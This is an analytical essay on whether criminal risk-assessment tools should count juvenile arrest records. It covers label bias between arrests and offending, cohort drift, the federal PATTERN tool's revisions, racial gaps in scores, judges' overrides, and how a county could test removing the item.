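Adding an item to a risk tool may make it worse at predicting crime even if it improves predictions of arrest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can happen when the outcome label is skewed. Developers often include every item that improves a prediction because they believe more information can't hurt.

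In their theorem, Y is new offending, Y′ is a new arrest, Z is the item in question and X is all the other items. Ŷ_XZ is the prediction of arrest from X and Z together, and Ŷ_X is the prediction from X alone. E stands for an average. The theorem compares how far each prediction falls from actual offending, using squared errors:

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

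If the result is positive, the tool predicts offending better without the item. The first two terms on the right measure how much the item helps explain arrests among people who are alike on the other items, and their sum is never negative. The last term depends on whether people whose predicted risk is higher because of the item offend more. If they don't, the last term can't offset the first two, and including the item makes the tool worse at predicting offending.

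An item that adds a fixed amount to the prediction therefore doesn't belong in a risk tool if, among people who are alike on all the other items, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. The same applies if it has no relation to offending among them.

The main example in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues is neighborhood. Suppose two men each have two past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily patrolled neighborhood. It takes fewer offenses to be arrested twice there, so the man who lives there has probably offended less than the other. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, he will probably offend less in the future too, but police are still more likely to arrest him again. A tool that takes neighborhood into account will correctly predict more arrests for him but wrongly imply that he will commit more crimes.

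The rule holds only if the error is systematic. If arrests differed from offending only by random noise unrelated to the items, adding items would generally help.

A test with medical data suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Some health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although they want to know who will be sick. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built one model with 150 items and another with 128 that left out past costs and demographic traits. Both predicted costs, but the smaller model found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to have lower medical costs than equally sick white patients.

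Using juvenile arrests to predict adult arrests is similar to using past medical costs to predict future ones, since each input is an earlier version of what the model predicts. But the smaller medical model still had direct information about patients' health, and a risk tool without past arrests usually has no comparable measure of behavior.

Researchers cannot directly test whether a juvenile record predicts crime, because nobody has a full record of who offended. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county and simulated later offending under different assumptions. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested there offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including it helped when they assumed that these people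 offended sufficiently more. Whether to include it therefore depends on which assumption is right, and the simulation cannot establish that.

### Applying the rule to juvenile arrests

Unlike a neighborhood, a juvenile arrest usually results partly from the person's own behavior. Among people who grew up under the same level of policing, those with a juvenile arrest have probably offended more than those without one, and the national survey suggests that many continue to offend for some years. Because a juvenile arrest is associated with both more arrests and more offending, the simple rule doesn't exclude it.

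However, a juvenile record can correctly indicate a higher risk of crime and still do harm if a tool overstates that risk. Suppose that, among people who are alike on everything else, 40 percent of those without a juvenile arrest commit a new crime and 44 percent of those with one do. Police catch a quarter of the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second. The rearrest rates are then 10 and 22 percent. A tool built on rearrests adds 12 percentage points for a juvenile arrest, when the real difference in offending is 4.

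The best weight here would be 4 points. The fitted weight is 8 points too high, while a weight of zero would be only 4 points too low, so dropping the item is better than keeping it as fitted. The theorem's equation shows that dropping any item that adds a fixed amount is better than keeping it as fitted if its weight for arrest is more than twice its weight for offending. Reducing the weight to 4 would be better still, but a county with only arrest data can't know that 4 is right.

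An appendix to the preprint by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) contains a simple model that shows how policing and behavior combine. It links policing, behavior and arrests at two points in time, measuring each in standard deviations. In their illustration, policing affects arrests with a strength of 0.4, behavior affects arrests with the same strength, and a person's earlier and later behavior have a covariance of 0.4. If neighborhood has no effect on behavior, early arrests are related to later outcomes as follows:

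| Source of the link | Link with later arrests | Link with later offending |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting exposure to police | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Lasting behavior | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Total | 0.224 | 0.16 |

Policing accounts for about 70 percent of the link between early and later arrests (0.16 of 0.224). Yet a tool with early arrests as its only item should keep them, because 0.224 is less than twice 0.16. If policing affected arrests with a strength of 0.6, the total in the middle column would be 0.424, and the tool would do better without the item. Dropping it becomes the better choice at a strength of about 0.51. These strengths are illustrative, not measured, but they show that a juvenile item can be worth keeping even if most of its apparent predictive power comes from policing.

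Real tools have other items, and one of them can reverse the result. Many tools also count adult arrests. Suppose 600 people each have one adult arrest, 400 from an area with heavy patrols and 200 from an area with light ones. In the light-patrol area, police mostly catch persistent offenders, so 70 percent of those 200 people will commit another crime, compared with 30 percent of the 400. Juvenile arrests were also much more common under heavy patrols:

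| | With a juvenile arrest | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy patrols: commit a new crime | 72 of 212 (34%) | 48 of 188 (26%) |
| Light patrols: commit a new crime | 21 of 27 (78%) | 119 of 173 (69%) |
| Everyone: commit a new crime | 93 of 239 (39%) | 167 of 361 (46%) |
| Everyone: rearrested | 20% | 15% |

(The last row assumes that police catch 60 percent of new offenders where patrols are heavy and 20 percent where they are light.)

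Within each area, people with a juvenile arrest are more likely to commit a new crime than people without one. In the whole group, however, they are less likely to, because most of them come from the area where people are arrested as adults after less offending. They are still more likely to be rearrested, so a tool with no information about policing would add points for the juvenile arrest, though by the simple rule it should leave the item out.

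Adding the area to the tool would not solve the problem. Police rearrest 18 percent of people from the heavy-patrol area and 14 percent of the others, so a tool built on arrests would rate the first group as riskier even though they commit far fewer new crimes.

The example depends on large differences in policing and on a juvenile arrest being only a weak sign of persistent offending. Those conditions are most plausible for shoplifting, drug possession and other offenses where officers have a lot of discretion. Grunwald found that Black youths had committed fewer property and drug offenses than white youths with as many arrests, and evidence from California indicates that one booking makes the next more likely. Both findings make the conditions more plausible. The conditions are much less plausible for the 19-year-old with three robbery adjudications. A court found each time that he had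 committed a serious crime, and the rule would exclude his record only if the record revealed almost nothing about his later behavior.

### Scores matched on simulated crimes

The same problem affects tests of whether a tool is fair. If each arrest of a Black person reflects fewer offenses than each arrest of a white person, a researcher who compares people with similar arrest records is comparing Black people with white people who have committed more offenses. Zilka and colleagues estimated the size of this effect and found much larger racial gaps in scores among people with similar crimes than among people with similar arrests.

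They took 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas, and worked out each person's score on four risk scales. They first matched people on age group, sex and the number of arrests for each type of offense. They then simulated the crimes missing from those records:

1. They estimated the chance that a crime leads to an arrest, for each type of crime and each group by age, sex and race. For drugs and drunk driving they used a national survey in which people report their own offenses. For other crimes they used a national survey of victims.
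2. They divided each group's arrests by that chance. If a group had 100 arrests for an offense and 5 percent of such offenses led to arrest, it had committed about 2,000 of them, and 1,900 were missing from the records.
3. They assigned the missing crimes at random to people in the group, favoring those with more arrests for the same offense.
4. They matched people again, this time on their total crimes rather than their arrests.

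The gaps between Black and white people, as a percentage of each scale's full range, were:

| Scale | Similar arrest records | Similar simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

(The paper's abstract gives the highest figure as 11.0.)

A gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point on the PSA's 1-to-6 scale for new arrests, which would change some people's scores but not most. The PSA doesn't use juvenile court records, so its gap arises from age and adult records alone. Dropping juvenile items from other tools would not remove gaps of this kind. The study doesn't estimate how much a juvenile item would add to them.

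The result depends heavily on the arrest rates used in the simulation. If police arrest Black people more often for the same offense, then Black people will have more arrests than other people who commit the same number of crimes, and a tool that counts arrests will score them higher. The simulation estimates the size of that effect, assuming the survey rates are right. But those rates are national, and policing in Harris County may differ. When Zilka and colleagues doubled the arrest rates for Black people, the PSA's gap for new arrests rose from 7.1 to 8.5 percent, and when they multiplied the rates by five, it reached 14.2 percent.

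The researchers also had no data on how closely missing crimes follow known arrests, so they tried several assumptions, and the gaps between Black and white people persisted under all of them. The main results assume that people with arrest records committed every missing crime. This is unrealistic, but more plausible assumptions generally narrowed the gaps only slightly. The figures for Hispanic people were much less stable because the victim survey included too few of them.

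### Tools built on an earlier generation

A juvenile record can also predict different things at different times. A tool's weights depend on how often police arrested people in the years its data cover. Juvenile arrests have fallen steeply since the mid-1990s, so a young defendant today grew up when they were much less common than they were for the people in older data.

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured the effect using data on 1,057 people from a Chicago study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of the city's children. They used data on those born between 1979 and 1988 to build models that predicted who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

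The models were accurate on average for the older group but predicted far too many arrests for the younger one. A model with six traits, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty, overpredicted the younger group's arrests by 89 percent, and one with 35 traits overpredicted them by 56 percent.

A risk tool built on data from an older generation can overstate a younger generation's risk of arrest, even if the tool counts juvenile arrests and those have become less common. Suppose 40 percent of the older generation had a juvenile arrest, and police arrested 60 percent of that group and 20 percent of the rest as adults. In the younger generation, only 20 percent have a juvenile arrest, and the adult arrest rates have fallen to 40 and 10 percent. The tool gives fewer people points for a juvenile arrest, but it still predicts that police will arrest 28 percent of the younger generation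 as adults, when the real figure is 16 percent. It overstates the risk both for people with a juvenile arrest and for those without one.

Montana and colleagues found much the same when they added arrest records to their models. When the two models included whether a person had been arrested at 17 or 18, one overpredicted arrests between ages 19 and 24 by about 67 percent and the other by about 35 percent. Adding arrests between ages 10 and 16 gave similar results, though the researchers could do this for only part of the older group because some juvenile records were incomplete.

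Overprediction occurred in every racial group, and with the six-trait model it was smallest among Black people. The earlier *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) also found that the generational difference in arrests did not vary significantly by race. An outdated tool is therefore a separate problem from racial bias, but it can still add to racial disparities. If it overstates everyone's risk, it pushes more people over a fixed cut-off, and members of a group with higher scores are often closer to that cut-off.

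Lowering all the predictions by the same amount would help but would not be enough, because the weights of individual items had changed too. Having a single parent, for example, was a much stronger predictor in the younger group. On average, only 53 percent of the people in the riskiest quarter under the old models remained there under new models built from the younger group's data.

A juvenile arrest may have become a stronger or weaker sign of later crime over time. If police now arrest only the most serious young offenders, a recent juvenile arrest may be a stronger sign than one from 1995. But if arrests have fallen mostly in lightly policed places, an arrest may now depend more on where someone grew up. When researchers re-estimated the weights in Colorado's CPAT with newer cases, the weight of an early first arrest fell by almost half, though differences between the samples could explain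 some of the drop.

The Chicago sample represents the general population, so the errors could be larger or smaller among people already facing charges. Arrests have stopped falling in many places, and a tool built while arrests were low would underpredict them if they rose again. Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools often, but New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it.

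### How much accuracy a juvenile item adds

The direct way to measure an item's value to a risk tool is to build the tool with and without it, then compare how well the two versions rank people by risk. The Chicago study doesn't report this comparison for juvenile arrests. It reports how far the models that included earlier arrests overpredicted.

Adding a juvenile record may improve accuracy only slightly when a tool already has several related items. In Chicago, going from six traits to 35 raised the models' accuracy for the older group only from 0.726 to 0.730, where 0.5 is chance. None of the added traits was an arrest, so this is only an analogy, but juvenile and adult arrests do overlap a good deal. In the sample used by Bersani and colleagues, 85 percent of the youths with an early arrest had at least one more by their late twenties. An arrest at 14 probably adds little to the prediction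 for a 30-year-old with four adult arrests, but it could add much more for a 19-year-old with no adult record. An average for all defendants could therefore hide most of the item's value.

Better prediction of rearrests would not settle whether a juvenile record predicts crime either. In the example of the 600 people with one adult arrest, the juvenile item would count as an improvement in a standard validation study because it helps predict who will be rearrested, even though it misleads the county about who will commit a crime.

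Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to measure the true outcome for a small group. A county could do this by asking a sample of released people, in confidence, what offenses they have committed. Even a sample too small to build a tool could show whether people with a juvenile arrest offend more than others with the same age and adult record. The other is to simulate offending under a wide range of assumptions and see whether the decision to keep the item changes. The county can keep the item with some confidence if it helps under every plausible assumption about policing, but if it helps only when juvenile arrests track behavior closely, the county should know that it is relying on that assumption.

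## Whether removing juvenile records narrows the gap

Removing juvenile records from a risk tool lowers the scores of people with juvenile arrests, who are disproportionately Black, so the racial gap in scores should narrow. How much it narrows depends on what a county does with the rest of the tool and how judges use the new scores.

### Where the weight goes

In the invented county tool, a 20-year-old with no record has a predicted risk of 30 percent, to which an adult conviction adds 20 points and a juvenile arrest adds 10. Suppose the county scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, all of them 20 years old. In group A, 200 people have an adult conviction and 180 have a juvenile arrest, including 100 with both. In group B, 400 have an adult conviction and 460 have a juvenile arrest, including 260 with both. The average predictions are:

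| Version of the tool | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the juvenile item | 35.8% | 42.6% | 6.8 points |
| Item deleted, other weights unchanged | 34.0% | 38.0% | 4.0 points |
| Item deleted, other weights refitted | 36.8% | 41.6% | 4.8 points |

Deleting the item narrows the gap by 2.8 points but makes the predictions too low on average. A careful developer will therefore refit the tool by recalculating the weights without the item. As in the earlier example, the weight of an adult conviction then rises from 20 points to 24. Group B has more adult convictions, so part of the gap returns.

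Cut-offs complicate the comparison. If the county calls a predicted risk of 40 percent or more "high," the original tool flags 280 people in group A and 600 in group B. The refitted tool flags only people with adult convictions, 200 in group A and 400 in group B. The gap between the groups falls from 32 percentage points to 20, but only because the tool flags fewer people. The county could have flagged exactly the same people by keeping the juvenile-record item and raising the cut-off to 50 percent.

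### What happened when PATTERN dropped an item

PATTERN, a risk tool used in federal prisons, offers a partial before-and-after comparison. It predicts whether someone leaving federal prison will return to custody or be arrested again within three years, and a low score can help a prisoner earn earlier release. Courts don't use it to set bail or sentences. It once gave heavy weight to a criminal record that began at a young age.

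The first version appeared in the Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* in July 2019. On the scale for any recidivism, a first conviction before 18 added 12 points for men and 15 for women. (The document labels this item age at first arrest in one table and age at first conviction in another.) About 18 percent of the 222,970 released prisoners in the data were in the under-18 category.

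After critics warned that the tool could perpetuate racial disparities, the department removed this item and another for surrendering voluntarily. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) reports that removing both reduced accuracy by about one percent. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the general scale's accuracy for male prisoners fell from 0.81 to 0.80 among white men and stayed at 0.78 among Black men. For female prisoners, it fell from 0.79 to 0.78 among white women and from 0.80 to 0.79 among Black women.

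The cost in accuracy was therefore small. The benefit is harder to judge, because the department's update doesn't compare the racial gap in scores or risk levels before and after the change. It does give the new points, which show how the treatment of young people changed:

| General scale | Men, 2019 | Men, 2020 | Women, 2019 | Women, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conviction before 18 | 12 | Removed | 15 | Removed |
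| First conviction at 18 to 24 | 8 | Removed | 10 | Removed |
| First conviction at 25 to 34 | 4 | Removed | 5 | Removed |
| Now aged 18 to 25 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 25 |

A 20-year-old man first convicted at 16 used to get 42 points from current age and age at first conviction, and now gets 35. A 25-year-old woman first convicted at 25 used to get 20 points and now gets 25, even though she went longer without a conviction. Some shift like this is expected because age at first conviction can't exceed current age. The two items therefore overlap, and current age takes on some of the weight when the other is removed. But the department changed several other items at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole increase in the weight on current age.

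The revised tool no longer scores age at first conviction, but an early conviction can still add points in other categories. One of the Department of Justice's examples is a 25-year-old man in prison for drug trafficking who was convicted of aggravated assault at 16 and of a nonviolent misdemeanor at 21. He gets 35 points for age, 16 for criminal history and 6 for a history of violence, which makes him "high risk." The assault is his only earlier violent offense, so it accounts for all 6 violence points, and it may also contribute to the 16 for criminal history.

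Racial disparities continued after the revision. In April 2020, Upturn (2020) and other advocates wrote that a federal memorandum that relied on PATTERN would give "priority treatment" to 7 percent of Black men in federal prison and 30 percent of white men. Those figures may reflect the earlier version of the tool. Clearer evidence comes from a 2023 review for the Department of Justice, which found that the general scales still overpredicted recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. The reviewers compared predictions with recorded outcomes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the scales overstate their offending by even more.

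The department has since tried changing the cut-offs. According to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, it told Congress that a new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias, but that other adjustments might make a difference. New cut-offs took effect on May 7, 2022, according to score sheets from NACDL, an association of defense lawyers. Comparing risk levels from 2019 and 2023 would therefore measure the combined effect of several changes.

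### Young defendants without a juvenile item

Some tools already depend mostly on age. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) analyzed 4,020 cases from ProPublica's Broward County file and found that age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in COMPAS violence scores. The current charge, juvenile arrests, earlier arrests and past imprisonment together explained about 20 percent. Defendants aged 18 had scores twice as high, on average, as those aged 40. Age explained only 27 percent of the variation in the general recidivism score.

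Adding juvenile arrests to a model that already included all the other facts explained at most another 5 percent of the variation in violence scores. Removing them could still matter for the few people in the file who had any, because an item can greatly change those people's scores and still explain little of the variation across everyone. The average defendant had 0.04 juvenile felony arrests and 0.07 juvenile misdemeanor arrests. The company also says that the violence score uses age at first adjudication, which the file doesn't contain. Some of the apparent effect of age could come from that item, and a juvenile past could still raise the score through it if the company dropped juvenile arrests.

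Other tools weigh youth heavily too. Stevenson and Slobogin compared the points for being 18 rather than 50 with the points for an adult record:

| Tool | Points for being 18 | Points for a record | The record in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 2 | 2 | Three or more violent convictions |
| Virginia, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 | Three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia, drugs | 8 | 5 | Three adult felony convictions |

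A research tool from the Center for Court Innovation, a nonprofit, goes further: none of its nine factors is a juvenile record. Picard, Watkins and colleagues built it to study New York City defendants in *Beyond the Algorithm*, and no court used it. A 19-year-old man with no record of any kind gets 16 points, 14 for his age and 2 for being male. The second-highest of the tool's five risk categories starts at 17, which he would reach if charged with felony drug possession. The 20-year-old accused of shoplifting would score 15 with or without a juvenile record from age 14.

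Removing juvenile items helps young defendants who have a juvenile record, but others can still get high scores almost entirely because of their age. Stevenson and Slobogin worry about how judges will read such scores. Courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency, but a "high risk" label can sound like a judgment of character. They imagine an 18-year-old facing a marijuana charge, with another marijuana charge pending and one missed court date. On COMPAS, he could get the same violence score as a 40-year-old charged with aggravated assault who has served time and has an armed robbery conviction.

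Their remedy is to tell the judge which three factors contributed most to each score. This would be especially useful after a county drops its juvenile item, since the judge could see that a teenager's score came mostly from his age and decide how much that should matter. Disclosure would have little effect on the racial gap. A heavier weight on age widens the gap only if Black defendants are younger on average than white defendants.

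### The gap that remains

A risk tool with no juvenile item can still produce a large racial gap in scores if it counts adult criminal history. According to a summary by Picard and colleagues, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied a federal tool in 2016 and found that Black people fell into higher risk categories because they had more past arrests and convictions.

Picard and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their own tool to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. The tool put 37 percent of Black defendants in the top two risk categories, compared with 29 percent of Hispanic and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no new arrest within two years, it flagged 23 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white ones. This gap arose even though the tool gave no points for juvenile records. Adding a juvenile item might have widened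 it, but they didn't test that.

These error rates cover only people who were released, because nobody can observe whether someone kept in jail would have missed court or been arrested again. Judges choose whom to release, so the people released may differ from those detained.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, got around this by comparing judges. New York City assigns bail judges to shifts by rotation, so judges working at the same court and time see similar defendants, but some judges release a much larger share than others. Suppose one judge releases 60 percent of defendants, and 25 percent of those released miss court or have a new arrest. Another judge releases 80 percent, and 30 percent of those released miss court or have a new arrest. If the trend continues in a straight line, the figure for a judge who released everyone would be 35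 percent.

The researchers did this separately for each race, using 595,186 cases before 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. In their most flexible version, they estimated that 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. They used the same method to estimate how often an algorithm's recommendations would coincide with those outcomes.

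The algorithm was a machine-learning model that used the current charge and criminal history but not race. The researchers set it to release 73 percent of defendants, the same share that the city's judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or have a new arrest. That difference accounted for about three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by the PSA, had a gap of 6.7 points between equally risky defendants. Neither figure isolates the effect of juvenile records, but both show that a tool can treat equally risky Black and white defendants differently without using race.

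Most of the 8 points comes from people who would have failed on release. The published estimates imply these recommendations:

| If released, the defendant would | White defendants recommended for release | Black defendants recommended for release |
|---|---|---|
| Miss court or have a new arrest | 65% | 49% |
| Do neither | About 85% | About 83% |

Among defendants who would fail, the algorithm wrongly predicted success much more often for white defendants than for Black defendants, but the racial difference in errors was small among those who would not fail. Comparing only false positives would therefore have missed most of the disparity. Picard and colleagues, however, found a wide gap in false positives in the same city. The two studies used different tools, years and definitions of failure. Both count new arrests, so they can't show whether people with equal risks of arrest would have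 committed equal numbers of crimes.

### Limiting where scores apply

A county can also narrow the gap by using scores in fewer cases. Picard and colleagues compared what New York's judges did in 2015 with two hypothetical policies. One would detain only people in the tool's highest risk category. The other would detain only people who were in the top two categories and also faced a violent felony or domestic violence charge.

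| Policy | Black defendants detained | Hispanic defendants detained | White defendants detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Highest risk category only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Violent or domestic violence charge and top two categories | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Relying on the highest category alone would detain fewer people of every race, but the ratio of Black to white detention rates would rise from 1.4 to 2.2. The policy that also considers the charge appears to halve detention and nearly eliminate the racial gap.

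That last result would be important if it is right, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. According to an endnote, a policy of detaining everyone with a violent or domestic violence charge, regardless of risk, would detain 15 percent of white defendants. Only 18 percent of white defendants were in the top two risk categories. For 13 percent to meet both conditions, nearly every white defendant with such a charge would have to be in those categories, although the tool gives no points for violence.

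The reported false positives raise the same doubt. The combined policy would detain 16 percent of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, but only 13 percent of all Black defendants. It would therefore detain Black defendants who had no new arrest at a higher rate than those who were rearrested, which is odd for a policy limited to high-risk defendants. The general idea is still sound, because a score can't widen the gap among people whom the court releases without consulting it, but how far the policy would narrow the gap in New York is uncertain.

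### Judges who know about the record anyway

A new tool changes who goes to jail only if judges follow it. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about how they use pretrial scores. One of them, called Judge Garcia in the paper, listed juvenile records, victims and weapons among the relevant facts that the scores omit, and she set aside scores that she thought understated the risk. One judge in 27 is little evidence of how common this view is, but her account shows how a judge can still consider juvenile records after they are removed from the score.

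Judge Garcia also ignored scores she thought were too high. She described a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal history. Many of the other judges distrusted high scores based on old records, which they saw as possible stand-ins for race and poverty. Some judges might therefore discount a juvenile arrest even if the tool counted it.

Judges have more reason to override a low score than a high one. Several told Esthappan that they feared releasing someone who then hurt somebody and ending up in the news. They face no similar scrutiny for detaining a person who would have caused no trouble. If the 19-year-old with three robbery adjudications gets a low score because the tool no longer counts them, a judge who learns of them has good reason to detain him anyway. Supporters of counting juvenile records would consider that the right result.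 The effect on the racial gap depends on whether judges respond in the same way to Black and white defendants with similar records, which the interviews don't show.

Judges may follow the scores more often than these examples suggest. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. But removing a contested item does little for defendants if judges don't use the tool. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed its instrument after years of opposition, and judges then ignored it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this partly to the changes, along with county customs about presentence reports and poor communication with judges.

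### How to test a removal

To find out whether dropping the juvenile item would help, a county should first refit its tool without it. The developer can build both versions from the same past cases and use each to score the same group of more recent defendants. Comparing the two sets of weights will show how much of the juvenile item's weight has moved to age or adult convictions. The developer should also check every other item for juvenile events, since items such as PATTERN's history of violence can include them.

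The next step is to compare the tool's accuracy and errors by race. *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) is a useful model. It examines the PSA using more than 200,000 defendants in two places, one mostly Black and the other mostly white. It separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether more Black people are placed in the higher risk categories, whether the tool's predictions are biased by race, and whether its accuracy and error rates differ by race. A county should count the failures its tool misses as well as its false positives, since most of the disparity in the New York algorithm was among people who would have failed. It should also report results separately for defendants under 25, because a juvenile item matters most for them.

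Both versions of the tool should flag the same share of defendants. Otherwise, the county may attribute a change to removing juvenile records when it came from detaining fewer people. Arnold and colleagues held this share constant by fixing their algorithm's release rate at 73 percent. Where courts assign judges roughly at random, the county can also use differences between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

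Once the new tool is in use, the county needs to record each score, the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any override, including whether anyone mentioned a juvenile record. The records should include overrides by pretrial officers, since *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes how they sometimes override a tool's recommendation themselves. The comparison should cover a long period. Esthappan cites research showing that after high-profile events, such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime, judges became more likely to impose harsher conditions than the score suggested. With only a few months of data, the county could mistake such an episode for an effect of the new tool.

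Judges' overrides could undo most of the expected change. Suppose the new tool stops flagging 100 Black defendants and 40 white defendants who have juvenile arrests, but judges still detain 60 of those Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. Then 40 more Black defendants and 30 more white defendants go home. The removal helps 10 more Black defendants than white ones, instead of the 60 more that the change in flags alone would suggest.
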